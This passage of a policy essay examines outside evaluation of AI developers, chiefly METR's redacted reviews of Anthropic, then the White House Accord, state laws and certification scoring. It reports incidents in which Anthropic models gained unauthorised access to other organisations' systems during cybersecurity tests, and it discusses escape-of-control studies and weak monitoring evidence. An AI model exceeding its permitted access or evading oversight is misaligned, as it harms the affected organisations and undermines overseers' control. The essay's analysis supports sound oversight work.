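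METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It did both, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out. METR found that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop progress from accelerating further, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

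METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second expert's opinion would be most useful for this kind of evidence, so readers lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the missing data were simple and conclusive.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR stated that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. The study was about whether agents working inside the companies could escape control, so it may have needed fewer trade secrets than a study of how fast a company's research is moving.

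Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, that if evaluators examine a company and report only a high-level judgement, nobody can tell whether they did a good job. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Publishing the evidence makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly. It also lets rival companies copy safety practices that work, and brings in scientists who have less to gain from fast development. Cotra says that anyone who carefully reads METR's earlier investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents can interpret it about as well as Cotra can. Readers of the November assessment cannot interpret it that well.

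One partial remedy would be to show the unredacted version in confidence to a third party, such as a government agency or a second group of evaluators, who could report whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

In a companion piece to the assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall pace rather than on what it had observed in current models. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's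 work prompted the announcement.

### Money, access and friends

METR is funded by donations. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from donors through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. It has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept access to their models and free "tokens", the units companies use to measure and bill model use. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

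This arrangement is better than the one in Gujarat, where factories paid their own pollution auditors. But METR still depends on companies for the access it needs to do its most important work, and until a law requires access, each company decides whether to grant it. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has some reason to soften the report.

Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto still makes a set of published reviews hard to interpret because readers don't see any that a company has blocked. New York's bias audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR took on the review before Anthropic announced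 greater access for independent evaluators, and it expects different terms in future.

That announcement is part of a larger plan. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR continuous, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

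Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

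The point about power seems right, and METR's good intentions can't solve that problem. The point about friendship is harder to weigh. METR has publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, that it had miscounted a survey and that its monitoring looked weak, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But each time, METR also agreed with the company's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. Those conclusions may have been correct, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if reviewers without such ties had reached them too. Such reviewers are hard to find, because people who understand how to train a frontier model mostly know others who do it for a living.

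A reviewer without authority can still be useful, partly because a company has to prepare for the review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

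*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. Anthropic staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for its Claude model to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to assemble the files for METR.

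This kind of review can't catch everything. METR warned in 2025 that its practices wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. A reviewer who reads a report and asks questions can find a weak argument or a miscounted answer. But to find an embarrassing experiment that the company left out of the report, the reviewer would probably need free access to the company's files, or an employee willing to mention it.

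Disclosure can also put companies at an unfair disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids this. Most of the criticism above exists because Anthropic wrote a long report and let METR read it. A developer that has published no such review may have better or worse safeguards, and the lack of published criticism doesn't show which.

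### The White House Accord

Outside audits may soon supplement the existing voluntary reviews. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

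The auditors are to be in place a month before the criteria they will apply, so companies risk choosing auditors before anyone knows what the work requires. A firm that is good at checking who has access to a server may be the wrong choice if the standards end up requiring tests of whether a model would evade monitoring. The delay itself is a smaller problem, because an auditor could spend January getting to know the company.

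What the standards cover also matters. *Internal controls are* the rules and routines a company uses to manage its own activities, such as requiring two people to approve a model's release. An auditor who checks these learns how the company runs itself, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. METR's October objection concerned the evidence instead. Anthropic had a process for assessing misalignment and had followed it, but the results weren't enough to rule misalignment out. A company with similarly insufficient evidence could pass an audit of its controls unless the standards also cover the quality of the evidence.

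The companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the Gujarat experiment applies here more directly than it does to METR. With only six companies, it would be fairly easy to assign and pay the auditors centrally. Someone could also repeat part of each audit.

### What the states require

State laws give outsiders different roles, and the word "audit" obscures how much those differences matter. The table compares the Accord with two state laws and a failed California bill.

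| Instrument | Status | Role for outsiders | What they compare the company with |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | A yearly independent audit | The bill's own requirements |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | None required; large developers disclose how they use outside assessors | The company's own published framework |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Signed in June 2026 | A pilot programme for "independent verification organisations" | Safety and governance objectives that the state defines |
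| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Auditors whom the companies hire | Minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they use third parties to assess that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that METR had read its report, without mentioning that METR found the evidence inadequate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on the Californian approach.

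SB 53 has a sensible rule about redaction. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule resembles the protection that METR negotiated for its November assessment. An investigator could later compare the published and full versions, which a reader of METR's assessment cannot do.

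Connecticut's pilot comes closest to certification in the strict sense, because people outside the company set the objectives and assess whether a system meets them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see it as early evidence that lawmakers want independent verification. Virginia's legislature also had a bill in 2026 on organisations that do this kind of verification. How informative the Connecticut assessments will be depends on how the state words its objectives. An objective such as "manages catastrophic risk appropriately" would leave an assessor with the same difficulty as the EU's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy.

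### Could a score have expressed what METR found?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed their own form of certification in July 2026. They compared ten existing instruments and found that none combined good governance, limits on risk, independently verified benefits and a signal that buyers could use. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, did well on assurance but scored "none" for both impact and market signalling.

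Their scheme would have to give standardised results that let buyers rank systems, evaluate systems in use and not just models, measure benefits as well as risks, be free of conflicts of interest with the AI industry, and produce a signal that markets can act on. Higher tiers of certificate would require stronger evidence. They don't give a worked example of a score, so METR's findings about Anthropic make a useful test.

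They draw partly on medicine, where researchers grade the strength of evidence separately from the result. A drug can have a large estimated benefit with weak evidence behind it, and doctors are used to reading both. A certificate that reported both could have recorded METR's October verdict quite well, as "risk probably low, evidence weak", and readers would have learned more from that than from a pass.

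Another of their models is LEED, a rating system for green buildings in which strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Such trade-offs would work badly in reviews of AI developers. The table shows scores for two imaginary developers, with a maximum of 25 points per item.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk from current models | 24 | 16 |
| Strength of the evidence | 8 | 18 |
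| Safeguards | 8 | 16 |
| Benefit to users | 24 | 14 |
| Total | 64 | 64 |

Developer A roughly fits METR's description of Anthropic: its risk is low, but more because its models are limited than because of its safeguards. Developer B has riskier models, perhaps because they are more capable, but better protection and better evidence. Their totals are equal, but A's first score could drop sharply with its next model, while B's is more likely to last. A scheme could require a minimum score for each item, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues want one for risk. If the minimum for safeguards were ten points, A would get no certificate. That might be the right result, but a ranking would no longer show the reason for it.

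The emphasis on real outcomes makes sense for software that sorts patients or job applicants, because harms and benefits occur often enough to count, but it is harder to apply to catastrophes, which may never occur. If catastrophes happened at random at a rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in three years would be e^(−3λ). This falls to 5% only when λ is about 1, so three years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates of about one a year or more, and a rate just below that would still be far from safe.

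Smaller incidents are more informative. A certifier could count how often models gain access to systems they shouldn't, as in Anthropic's four cases, and require companies to search for such incidents in the same way. The search matters as much as the count, because ranking companies on reported incidents alone would reward those that searched least. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it searched again.

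Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect the objection that the necessary measurements don't exist yet. They answer that frontier developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise this evidence and have someone verify it. That may be true for ordinary products, but for loss of control over advanced AI, Cotra thinks the first task is to produce far more evidence. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports support Cotra, since METR complained that the evidence fell short, and more consistent formatting wouldn't have fixed that.

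Unlike a long review, a score would contain no trade secrets. In November, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted the supporting evidence. A certifier could therefore publish a score even if the company allowed it to publish nothing else. But buyers would then have to trust the certifier completely, so the requirement that it have no conflict of interest with the industry would be very important. METR might not meet that requirement, given its social ties and its free access to models.

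The most useful certificate for the July models would probably have been a few sentences long. It could have stated that the risk was probably low, that the evidence was weak, that the conclusion depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and that the certificate would lapse when Anthropic began to use a more capable model. Someone would have had to check that last condition almost immediately, because Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time METR published its review on 20 October.
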